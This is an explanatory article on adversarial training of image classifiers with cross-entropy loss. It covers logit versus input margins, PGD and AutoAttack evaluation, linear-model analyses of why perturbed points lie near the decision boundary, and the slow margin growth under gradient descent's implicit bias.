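# Cross-entropy adversarial training, the decision boundary and unstable training

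## What does it mean for a training point to be near the decision boundary?

Adversarial training is a way of fitting a classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs do not alter its answers. An ordinary image classifier may label a photograph correctly, then mislabel it after someone shifts every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. At each step, adversarial training searches for the worst small change to each training image for the current model, then fits the model to the changed image. The training loss is usually cross-entropy.

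A recurring argument is that adversarial training with cross-entropy loss pushes training points towards the decision boundary (the border in input space between predicted classes), which puts minimizing the loss in conflict with robustness and makes training unstable. Whether this is right depends on which points the argument is about and what "near" means.

### Logits, loss and boundary

A classifier with K classes turns an input x into K raw scores, the logits z₁ to z_K, and predicts the class with the highest. Softmax converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum, so that class i receives

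p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the true class y. Suppose a network gives an image the logits 2, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and horse. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a dog, 1.41 if it shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a horse. For a dog picture, the loss keeps falling as the dog logit rises relative to the others, but it never reaches zero.

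The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs at which their logits are equal (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, 2026). With more than two classes, only ties for the highest logit matter. A tie between cat and horse doesn't change the prediction if the logit for dog is well above both. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) accordingly treats the whole boundary as the union of the surfaces that separate each pair of predicted regions.

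On the decision boundary, the two leading classes have equal probability, which cannot exceed one half. If one of them is the true class, the loss is at least ln 2, about 0.69, and with ten classes it can be as high as ln 10, about 2.30. A loss below ln 2 therefore guarantees a correct prediction, but with more than two classes, points on the boundary can have different losses.

### One step of adversarial training

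The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and a later survey, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, still gives it as the common one. With θ for the model's weights, L for the loss, δ for the perturbation and ε for the perturbation budget, the problem is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

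The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the examples the attack produces. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of δ. For images, this is usually the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any one pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit on this change is 8 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255, often written 8/255.

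Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. PGD starts from a random point within the budget around the clean image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It then moves every pixel one fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range:

x_(t+1) = Proj( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) ).

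For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Seven steps could change a pixel by 14 units, so the projection limits the change to 8. The weights stay fixed during these steps. The optimiser then holds the perturbed point fixed and takes one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss there. In this plain version, the loss does not include the clean image.

By Danskin's theorem, a weight step computed at one perturbed point improves the worst case over all allowed perturbations if the loss is continuously differentiable and that point exactly maximizes it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that neither condition holds here, because common network layers have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so they relied on empirical evidence. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly,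 with no outliers. During training, the loss on perturbed points fell steadily. The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same wide architecture reached 95.2% on clean images.

The perturbed point is the worst case only for the weights used to compute it. Once the weights are updated, PGD has to run again the next time the image is used, so the attack and the model could cycle, each changing in response to the other. The best-known variant of adversarial training is TRADES, proposed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). Its loss is the loss on the clean point plus a penalty on how much the prediction changes under perturbation. With many classes, according to *THAT* (2021), this penalty is the KL divergence between the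 predicted probabilities for the clean and perturbed points.

### Two margins

"Near the boundary" can refer to a distance between images or a gap between scores, and papers use the word "margin" for both.

The input margin of a correctly classified point is its distance to the decision boundary in input space. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define it as the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, write the two side by side:

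logit margin: φ(x) = z_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of z_j(x)

input margin: R(x) = min ‖x̂ − x‖ over all x̂ with φ(x̂) = 0

Both are zero on the boundary itself. Away from it they can part company completely. Take a classifier on a single number x, with two classes whose boundary lies at x = 0, and a point of the first class at x = 0.5:

logits (x, −x): logit margin 1, input margin 0.5, loss 0.31

logits (2x, −2x): logit margin 2, input margin 0.5, loss 0.13

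Doubling the logits has doubled the logit margin and more than halved the loss, but it has not changed any input's label or moved the boundary. A network can do the same by scaling up the weights of its last layer. So a falling cross-entropy or a growing logit margin is not by itself evidence that points are moving away from the boundary in the sense that matters to an attacker.

In the one-dimensional example, dividing the logit margin by its slope gives the exact input margin, which is 1/2 in the first case and 2/4 in the second. In a deep network the slope varies from place to place, so this formula doesn't hold and finding the input margin requires a search. Computing the logit margin takes only one evaluation of the network, which makes it an appealing substitute. Xu and colleagues object to the substitution because a larger logit margin does not necessarily mean a larger input margin.

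*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* notes that an adversarial example found by an attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. Xu and colleagues used an attack called FAB, which repeatedly projects onto a linear approximation of the boundary, and they claim only that it reliably finds locally nearest points.

Input margins also depend on the norm, so a margin quoted without its norm is hard to interpret. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, scaled here from 0 to 1. A perturbation that changes each number by 8/255 stays within the usual ℓ∞ budget, but its Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm) is about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 often set for the same images.

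### Robust accuracy and how to measure it

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a named attack within the budget. Zhang and colleagues split robust error into natural error, the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong, and boundary error, the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary. Against a perfect attack, robust accuracy is therefore the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose input margin exceeds ε. If a model gets 13 of 100 images wrong and another 40 lie within ε of the boundary, its robust accuracy is 47%. This share does not depend on the logit margin or on how far the input margin exceeds ε.

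Real attacks are imperfect. When one fails, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed it, so a measured robust accuracy can only be too high. PGD on cross-entropy has a particular way of missing, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace to the scale of the logits. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is

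(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of p_i ∇z_i.

When p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, both terms are nearly zero. Multiplying the logits in the example above by 1,000 makes the gap between them 1,000. In single-precision arithmetic, which networks normally use, the wrong class's probability and the gradient are then both exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to move in, even though the boundary is still 0.5 away.

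This happens in real networks. Croce and Hein examined a published CIFAR-10 defence with 81.30% clean accuracy and found that its input gradients were zero in almost every coordinate. Under a cross-entropy attack with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, the model still classified 79.67% of test images correctly, which would make it almost perfectly robust. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, gave PGD a usable gradient, and accuracy under attack was much lower.

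Their remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that counts an input as robust only if all four fail on it. Two of the attacks run Auto-PGD, one on cross-entropy and the other on a loss that divides one difference between logits by another, so that rescaling the logits does not change it. The other two are FAB and Square Attack, which uses random search and needs no gradients. Under the full ensemble, the 79.67% fell to 40.22%.

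AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models from published defences. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Results for plain adversarial training changed much less. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy of 44.75%, and AutoAttack gave 44.04%. The large overstatements came mostly from defences that had changed the loss, the architecture or the training procedure, so PGD figures are most suspect when they are used to support a replacement for cross-entropy.

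AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimal test. One defence scored 18.50% under the full AutoAttack ensemble, but a longer run of Square Attack alone, on 500 images, reduced this to 8.0%. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, therefore lists the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure.

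### Three claims in one sentence

"Adversarial training drives points to the boundary" can now mean at least three things.

The claim that training points are near the decision boundary may refer to perturbed points, the inputs on which the model trains. Testing it requires locating x + δ relative to the boundary when the weights are updated. The claim can be true even if every clean point is far from the boundary. With a budget of 8 pixel units, for example, a clean image whose input margin is 9 may have a perturbed version only 1 unit from the boundary.

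The claim may instead be that clean training images have, on average, a smaller input margin than they would have had under ordinary training. Supporting this requires comparing input margins between two networks that differ only in how they were trained, or within one network over time. Paiton and colleagues made nearly this comparison when they measured ℓ2 distances for 100 CIFAR-10 images under natural and adversarial training. But these were test images that the networks already classified correctly, so the result applies to training points only by analogy.

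The claim may instead be about individual clean points, some of which move closer to the boundary while others move away. An average can't show this. Suppose three training images have input margins of 3, 6 and 12 pixel units before a stretch of training and 2, 9 and 16 after it. The mean has risen from 7 to 9, and the number of images robust at a budget of 8 has risen from one to two, but the image that started closest to the boundary is now even closer. Finding such cases requires following individual points through an update. Xu and colleagues did this by computing how fast the input margin of each correctly classified point in a training batch grew or shrank.

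## Why do the perturbed points lie close to the boundary?

For a linear classifier, the attack moves every training point towards the boundary by exactly the full budget ε. Deep networks are not linear, but the linear case shows which parts of the argument depend on cross-entropy and which would still hold with a different loss.

### The shift in a linear classifier

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, computes a score w·x + b, where x is the input, w holds one weight for each input value and b is a constant. It predicts +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative, so its decision boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero. Multiplying the score by the label gives the signed score y(w·x + b), which is positive for a correct prediction and equals the logit margin in this two-class case.

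A perturbation δ changes the signed score by y(w·δ), and the worst δ is the one that lowers it most. Under an ℓ∞ budget every input value can move by ε independently of the others, so the worst perturbation moves each one against the sign of its weight: δ = −yε sign(w). An input value with weight w_i then lowers the signed score by ε|w_i|, and all of them together lower it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Under an ℓ2 budget the worst perturbation heads straight for the boundary, and the drop is ε times the Euclidean length of w. The general rule, which Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, state for any ℓr budget, is

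min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖*.

Here ‖w‖* is the dual norm of w, the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has size 1. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) obtains the same drop from Hölder's inequality, which bounds w·δ by the size of δ times ‖w‖*.

The dual norm also converts scores into distances. A correctly classified point reaches the boundary when ε‖w‖* equals its signed score, so its input margin is m = y(w·x + b)/‖w‖*. Substituting this gives

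worst signed score = ‖w‖* (m − ε).

The model therefore trains on a point at margin m as though its margin were m − ε. If m is smaller than ε, the new margin is negative and the perturbed point lies on the wrong side of the boundary. With a budget of 8 pixel units, for example, a point 5 units from the boundary on the correct side moves to 3 units on the wrong side. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) derives the ℓ2 version and describes adversarial training as a translation of the data relative to the loss. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) points out that the perturbation depends on the label and the weights but not on x, so all the points of one class move in parallel and both classes move towards the boundary.

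The shift can be large compared with ordinary margins. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images, but 99% of images perturbed with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. One step along the sign of the gradient is the exact worst case for a linear model, so the 99% error rate means that nearly every image lay within 0.25 of the boundary. If adversarial training had started from that classifier, nearly all its perturbed points would have been across the boundary.

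With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary with the true class. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the gap between the true score and the score of rival j can shrink by up to ε‖w_j − w_y‖₁, which appears in the bounds of *WAT* (2023). A single perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of every class, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, so a point may move the full distance towards one rival and much less towards another. The perturbation with the highest cross-entropy does not always change the prediction, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

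### What cross-entropy adds

The derivation needs only a loss that rises as the signed score falls. Awasthi and colleagues list the hinge, logistic and exponential losses as examples, and two-class cross-entropy is the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−u)), where u is the signed score. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) proves the same shift under an ℓ2 budget for any increasing function of the negative signed score. Replacing cross-entropy with another decreasing loss therefore leaves the worst perturbed points in the same places, as long as the weights are the same.

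The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), is exactly zero once u reaches 1. If a point is far enough from the boundary that u stays at 1 or more under every allowed perturbation, all of those perturbations give the same loss. Balcan and colleagues prove that any of them is then optimal for the attacker. Cross-entropy keeps decreasing as u grows, so an exact attack on it pushes even the most distant points by the full ε.

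A larger difference lies in how much each point counts in the weight update. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to w at a perturbed point x′ is

−(1 − p) y x′,

where p is the probability that the model gives the true class at x′. The factor 1 − p is close to 0 for a confident correct prediction, exactly 1/2 on the boundary and close to 1 far out on the wrong side. In terms of the clean margin it equals 1/(1 + exp(‖w‖*(m − ε))). The attack therefore moves a point closer to the boundary and, by doing so, makes it count for more.

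Other losses weight points differently. The hinge loss gives full weight to every point with u below 1 and none to the rest. A linear loss, −u, gives every point the same weight.

Under cross-entropy, a point's weight keeps growing beyond the boundary, so the points furthest on the wrong side count most. *Mixing between the Cross Entropy and the Expectation Loss Terms* (2021) questions whether this is useful even in ordinary training. It describes a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. After 70 of 90 epochs, the network misclassified 2,623 of 10,000 test images while giving their true class a probability below 0.2. In training, such images would have a weight above 0.8. They were unlikely to improve by the end of the run, and the paper suggests concentrating on misclassified images nearer the boundary.

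### Two points on a line

In a one-dimensional example, one point is at x = +1 with label +1 and another is at x = −1 with label −1. The score is wx, with no constant, and ε = 0.8. The boundary is at 0 for any positive w, and the attack moves the points to +0.2 and −0.2. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) finds that, for one-dimensional logistic regression in general, the attack always moves a point by the full ε, in a direction set by the label and the sign of the weight.

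At w = 5, each perturbed point has a signed score of 1. The model gives the point's true class a probability of 0.731, so the point's weight in the update is 0.269. The corresponding clean point has a signed score of 5 and would have a weight of 0.0067, about one-fortieth as much.

Now move the clean points in to +0.5 and −0.5 and keep the budget at 0.8. For any positive w, the attack carries the first point to −0.3 and the second to +0.3, so both end up on the wrong side. The worst-case loss is the same for each point:

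log(1 + exp(−0.5w + 0.8|w|)).

The exponent is 0.3w for positive w and 1.3|w| for negative w, so the loss rises in both directions from its minimum at w = 0. For the points at ±1, the exponent is −w + 0.8|w|. This equals −0.2w when w is positive, so the loss keeps falling towards zero as w grows.

| w | Worst-case loss, points at ±1 | Worst-case loss, points at ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.95 | 1.54 |
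| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.70 |
| 25 | 0.007 | 7.50 |

The worst-case loss is lowest at w = 0, even though any positive w would classify both clean points correctly. At w = 0 every input has a score of zero, so the model assigns no class. Training may not settle at this minimum, because the weight can jump from one side of zero to the other.

The two cases help settle a disagreement about MNIST. In the formula for the worst signed score, ε‖w‖* acts as a penalty on large weights inside the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this penalty to fade once predictions became confident, though they warned that adversarial training would worsen underfitting in a model that already fits poorly. Galloway and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier with a budget of 0.25 and found that the penalty did not fade. The sign of m − ε explains both positions, because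 larger weights lower the loss of a point whose margin exceeds ε and raise the loss of a point whose margin falls short. Galloway and colleagues' classifier had about 71% accuracy under attack, so roughly 29% of test images had margins below ε. If a similar share of training images did too, those images kept pushing the weights to shrink.

### How weight concentrates on the points nearest the boundary

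Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, use the factor 1 − p to compare a point near the boundary with one further away. They fix the length of w at 1 and assume that the nearer point has the larger gradient both with and without the attack. They then prove that the attack widens the difference between the two gradient norms if ε is less than the average of the two points' distances from the boundary. As ε grows beyond that, both points move far onto the wrong side, where 1 − p approaches 1 for both.

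The result applies to the difference between two points' weights, not to their ratio. If we add a third point at x = 2 to the first example, again with w = 5 and ε = 0.8, the attack raises its weight from 0.000045 to 0.0025 and raises the weight of the point at x = 1 from 0.0067 to 0.269. The difference between the weights grows from 0.0067 to 0.266, but the ratio of the nearer point's weight to the further point's falls from about 147 to about 109. Cross-entropy already favoured the nearer point, and the attack makes that point's gradient large enough to affect training.

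Lee and colleagues also measured something close to this in deep networks. They took the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images that models got wrong most often during training and the 10,000 they got wrong least often, and trained networks with budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8 pixel units. For each image they computed the length of the difference between the vector of predicted probabilities and the correct label, a common stand-in for the size of the gradient. It stayed small for the easy images in every network and rose markedly with the budget for the hard ones. Comparing separate networks mixes the effect of the attack with that of different training, but within the network trained at a budget of 8, the attack also raised the error more on hard images than on easy ones. Lee and colleagues chose the images by how hard they were to learn, not by distance to the boundary, so the result is consistent with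 the theorem but does not test it directly.

### Why the classes must be more than 2ε apart

The failure with the points at ±0.5 doesn't depend on the classifier being linear. Suppose two training points with different labels lie no more than 2ε apart. The point halfway between them is within ε of both, so the attack can turn either one into the same input. If a model gives that input probability q for the first label, it can give at most 1 − q to the second. The average cross-entropy of the two is lowest at q = 1/2, where it equals ln 2. So no network can bring the pair's average worst-case loss below about 0.69, the loss at w = 0 in the table. With a budget of 0.8, 2ε is 1.6, so this limit applies to the points at ±0.5, which are 1 apart, but not to the points at ±1, which are 2 apart.

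A linear classifier needs more than this. Points at −1, 0 and +1 with labels −1, +1 and −1 are far enough apart for a budget of 0.4, but no single threshold separates them. For linear models, some flat boundary must separate the classes and stay more than ε away from every training point, so ε must be smaller than γ, the largest margin that any linear classifier can achieve on the data. For two points at +γ and −γ, this means a gap of more than 2ε. Charles and colleagues assume this condition, and *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (2021) makes a similar assumption. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows a related limit, that if the means of two classes are close together, any linear classifier with a low error rate is easy to fool.

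Very large budgets break the condition on real images. With pixels between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Galloway and colleagues found that their MNIST classifier failed to train at ε = 0.5 and attributed the failure to the model's limited capacity, but a larger model could not have succeeded either. In *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, Hayes (2020) trained a deep network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 127 pixel units, which can bring any image to within one unit of the same grey. The network's test accuracy never rose above 10%, the level of random guessing.

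At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8, however, two images can share a perturbed version only if they differ by no more than 16 units in every one of their 3,072 values. Photographs of different things will rarely be that similar, so this strict kind of overlap is unlikely to explain unstable training at ordinary budgets.

Classes can still overlap on individual features. Balcan and colleagues study data in which each feature has mean +μ in one class and −μ in the other, and they call a feature non-robust if |μ| is at most ε. The attack can make the two class means meet or cross on such a feature, even if another feature keeps the classes more than 2ε apart.

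### Clean margins can still be large

In the example with points at ±1, the perturbed points are 0.2 from the boundary and the clean points are 1 away, which is as far as any linear classifier can put them. These distances are the same for every positive w. The perturbed points are close to the boundary because of the perturbation budget, so their closeness is not evidence that the clean points have moved closer.

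The perturbed points' closeness to the boundary can help enlarge the clean margin. On MNIST, only about 1% of test images lay more than 0.25 in ℓ∞ distance from the boundary of Goodfellow and colleagues' ordinary classifier. For Galloway and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier, about 71% did, with a clean accuracy of around 96%. Galloway and colleagues were critical of this classifier because an attacker could reduce it to guessing by setting a small number of well-chosen pixels to 1. This weakness is a reason to distrust the gain under other kinds of attack, but the ℓ∞ margins did grow.

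Charles and colleagues prove a version of this for linearly separable data with ε below γ. Gradient descent on the perturbed points gives every clean point a margin of at least ε after a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε), whereas gradient descent on the clean points can take exponentially many. Training on clean points is slow because once the model classifies a point with confidence, the factor 1 − p is tiny and the point barely moves the boundary. Perturbing the point keeps the factor large until the clean margin exceeds ε. Their proof uses the ln 2 threshold. If the average worst-case loss over n points is at most (ln 2)/n, no point has a loss above ln 2, so no perturbed point is on the wrong side of the boundary.

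Training slows down as ε approaches γ. For the perceptron, a linear learner that updates only on its mistakes, Charles and colleagues bound the number of updates by ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))² when no input is longer than 1. With γ = 1, this allows 5 updates at ε = 0.4 and 81 at ε = 0.8.

The fast result depends on gradient steps as well as the perturbed points. Charles and colleagues also consider a learner that may choose any classifier separating all the clean and perturbed points seen so far, and in the worst case it needs exponentially many rounds to reach a large margin. The proof of the fast result covers gradient steps on the logistic loss. In that setting, the weight that cross-entropy gives to points near the boundary helps robustness.

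### Curved boundaries and imperfect attacks

In a deep network the score does not change at a constant rate, so the identity "m becomes m − ε" is replaced by a lower bound. A perturbation of size ε can shorten the distance to the boundary by at most ε, so a point with clean margin m > ε stays at least m − ε away. With a linear classifier, the attack shortens the distance by the full ε. With a curved boundary, the direction that raises the loss fastest may not lead to the nearest part of the boundary, and the perturbed point can end up further away than m − ε.

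Galloway and colleagues give a first-order version for networks under an ℓ2 budget:

p_y(x + δ) ≈ p_y(x) − ε‖∇ₓ p_y(x)‖₂.

The attack lowers the true-class probability by ε times the local slope, so two images with the same input margin can lose very different amounts of probability. This formula is reliable only while the slope stays roughly constant across the perturbation. Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of decision boundaries in two image networks, ResNet-50 and the much larger WideResNet-70-16, and found largely consistent profiles, so the curvature does not seem to be specific to one architecture.

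When m is smaller than ε, a successful attack continues past the boundary because the loss keeps rising on the other side. The gap between clean and robust accuracy in the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues means the attack went past the boundary for about two test images in five. Many perturbed points in real training are probably better described as misclassified than as close to the boundary.

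Weak attacks cause the opposite error. PGD may stop at a point with a lower loss than the worst case, and the model then trains on an input that is further from the boundary than it should be. Galloway and colleagues describe earlier work on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which adversarial training often led to a degenerate solution, shaping the network's loss so that the training attack produced only weak examples that were easy to classify. The worst-case points for such a network may be close to the boundary or beyond it, while the perturbed points it trains on are not.

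## Why can cross-entropy leave small margins once every point is classified correctly?

A classifier trained only on clean points can classify its whole training set correctly and still have a decision boundary close to those points. In *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) trained a four-layer convolutional network to tell planes from horses in CIFAR-10. The network made no errors on the training images and classified 93.65% of the test images correctly, but small perturbations found with PGD were enough to change its answers on the training images. The perturbation budget cannot explain these small margins, because the network was trained without perturbations. Nar and colleagues attribute them to cross-entropy combined with gradient descent and the way networks represent their inputs.

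### The loss can fall while the boundary stays put

Once a network classifies every training point correctly, scaling up its last layer lowers the loss on every point without moving the decision boundary, as doubling the logits did in the earlier example. Further scaling brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but the loss never reaches zero at finite weights, so no finite set of weights minimizes it.

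A boundary in a bad place can therefore have a lower loss than one in a good place. Suppose the two points are again at +1 and −1, with a score wx + b. With w = 5 and b = 0, the boundary is halfway between them and each point has a loss of 0.0067. With w = 100 and b = −90, the boundary is at 0.9, only 0.1 from the point at +1, but the loss at that point is 0.00005 and the loss at the other is even smaller. These losses are lower because w is much larger. With w = 100 and b = 0, the loss at each point is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so at equal scale the central boundary has the lower cross-entropy.

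Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Stationary Point Losses for Robust Model*, argue that in practice training lowers the loss by scaling up the network's outputs instead of moving the boundary. They trained a two-layer network on two classes shaped as line segments, separable with a vertical margin of 1.8. Under cross-entropy, the boundary separated the classes but did not maximise its distance to either one. As training went on, the zone of low confidence around the boundary narrowed and some of the last layer's weights kept growing. From the same starting weights, a loss with a minimum at a finite logit gave a boundary parallel to the segments.

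Gao and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that for any network that classifies the whole training set correctly, some other set of weights also does so with a lower loss. In the proof, they adjust the first layer to shift the boundary by an amount too small to reach any training point, then scale up the last layer until the loss is lower than before. The loss can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero with many different boundaries, including some very close to the data. They conclude that cross-entropy cannot guarantee a robust boundary. But the theorem only compares loss values and doesn't cover how the weights change during training, so it doesn't show which of these boundaries gradient descent selects.

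### Which boundary gradient descent selects

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for linear classifiers on linearly separable data, gradient descent turns the weights towards the maximum-margin separator, the boundary whose ℓ2 distance to the nearest training point is as large as possible. A hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), an older method that maximises the margin explicitly, has the same solution. The theorem holds from any starting point if the step size is small enough, and a version of it covers cross-entropy with more than two classes. Researchers call this tendency an implicit bias because the loss contains no term for the margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the weight vector's length grows without limit while its direction settles.

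The growing scale of the weight vector produces the large margin. For a confident prediction, the factor 1 − p, which sets how much a point counts in the update, is close to exp(−u), where u is the signed score. If one point is at distance 1 from the boundary and another is at distance 1.2, a weight vector of length 10 gives them signed scores of 10 and 12, and the nearer point counts exp(2), or about 7.4, times as much. At length 50 the scores are 50 and 60, and the nearer point counts about 22,000 times as much. Eventually only the nearest points affect the weight vector's direction, and they keep turning the boundary until no turn would increase its distance from all of them.

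This depends on the loss having an exponential tail. With a loss of 1/u, the nearer point would count 1.44 times as much as the farther one at every scale, so distant points would keep pulling the boundary away from the maximum-margin position. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) prove in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin direction for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, and that this fails for heavier tails. Within that family, exponential tails like cross-entropy's give the best convergence rate at a fixed step size. Cross-entropy is therefore one of the better losses for the margin when training linear classifiers on separable data.

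### Why the margin grows so slowly

The best rate is still very slow. Soudry and colleagues show that after t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every data set. The logarithm comes from the shrinking gradient. Each extra unit of signed score at the nearest points cuts the gradient by a factor of about 2.7, so the next unit takes about 2.7 times as many steps. The remainder does not grow, but it becomes a smaller share of w(t) only as fast as log t increases.

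The gap between the margin and its maximum therefore shrinks as 1/log t, while the loss falls as 1/t. Halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps. A margin that is 0.1 short of the maximum after a thousand steps would be about 0.05 short after a million and 0.025 short after a trillion. Between the thousandth and the trillionth step, the loss would fall by a factor of a billion. Someone who stops training when the loss looks negligible may leave the boundary well away from its maximum-margin position. For the exponential loss, Nacson and colleagues improve the rate to log t/√t by increasing the step size to offset the vanishing gradient.

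Soudry and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a convolutional network, which they trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

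The last layer's weights kept growing at a roughly logarithmic rate, and the error on held-out images kept falling slowly after the training loss was tiny. The validation loss rose meanwhile, because larger weights make the remaining mistakes more confident. Soudry and colleagues infer that some sort of margin may have been improving. They tracked errors and losses, not distances to the boundary, so this is only a plausible reading.

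The boundary's slow movement may also explain part of what Gao and colleagues saw. Pictures of the boundary at a few points in training do not show whether it has stopped or is still moving at a logarithmic rate. But the linear theorem does not cover their two-layer network, so the boundary may have been moving toward somewhere other than the middle.

If growing weights let the loss fall before the margin grows, limiting the weights should help the margin grow. Liu and Chan (2022) tested this in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization* using weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. They measured an "effective margin", which is the logit margin divided by its local slope. In a deep network, this only approximates the ℓ2 input margin.

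On MNIST, raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 increased the mean effective margin on test images from 0.79 to 1.12. Clean accuracy stayed at about 98%, and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 4.7% to 24.4%. The same change had a much smaller effect on CIFAR-10, where the mean margin rose from 0.23 to 0.30 and accuracy under a 10-step attack rose from 0.50% to 0.68%. Stronger weight decay increased the CIFAR-10 margin further, to 0.41, but clean accuracy fell from 82% to 56%. Liu and Chan plot margins only for correctly classified images, so some of that last increase may come from harder images being misclassified and dropping out of the average. Unchecked scale seems to contribute to the small margins on MNIST, but only slightly on CIFAR-10.

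### How the bias term can tilt the boundary

Nar and colleagues have a different explanation, which would hold even if training ran forever. Their Theorem 1 concerns a linear classifier and two linearly separable classes whose points all lie in an affine subspace, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface that need not pass through the origin. If gradient descent minimises cross-entropy on these points, then

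margin ≤ 1 / √(1/γ² + B² Σ_k Δ_k²).

Here γ is the largest ℓ2 margin that a linear classifier can achieve on the data. The index k runs over a set of perpendicular directions in which the points do not vary, and Δ_k is the coordinate that all points share in direction k. B is the bias of the learned boundary w·x + B = 0, after rescaling w and B so that the smallest difference in w·x between points in opposite classes is 2.

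With γ = 1, B = 1 and Σ_k Δ_k² = 99, the bound is 1/√100 = 0.1. The learned boundary is therefore at most 0.1 from the nearest point, although another linear boundary would be at least 1 from every point.

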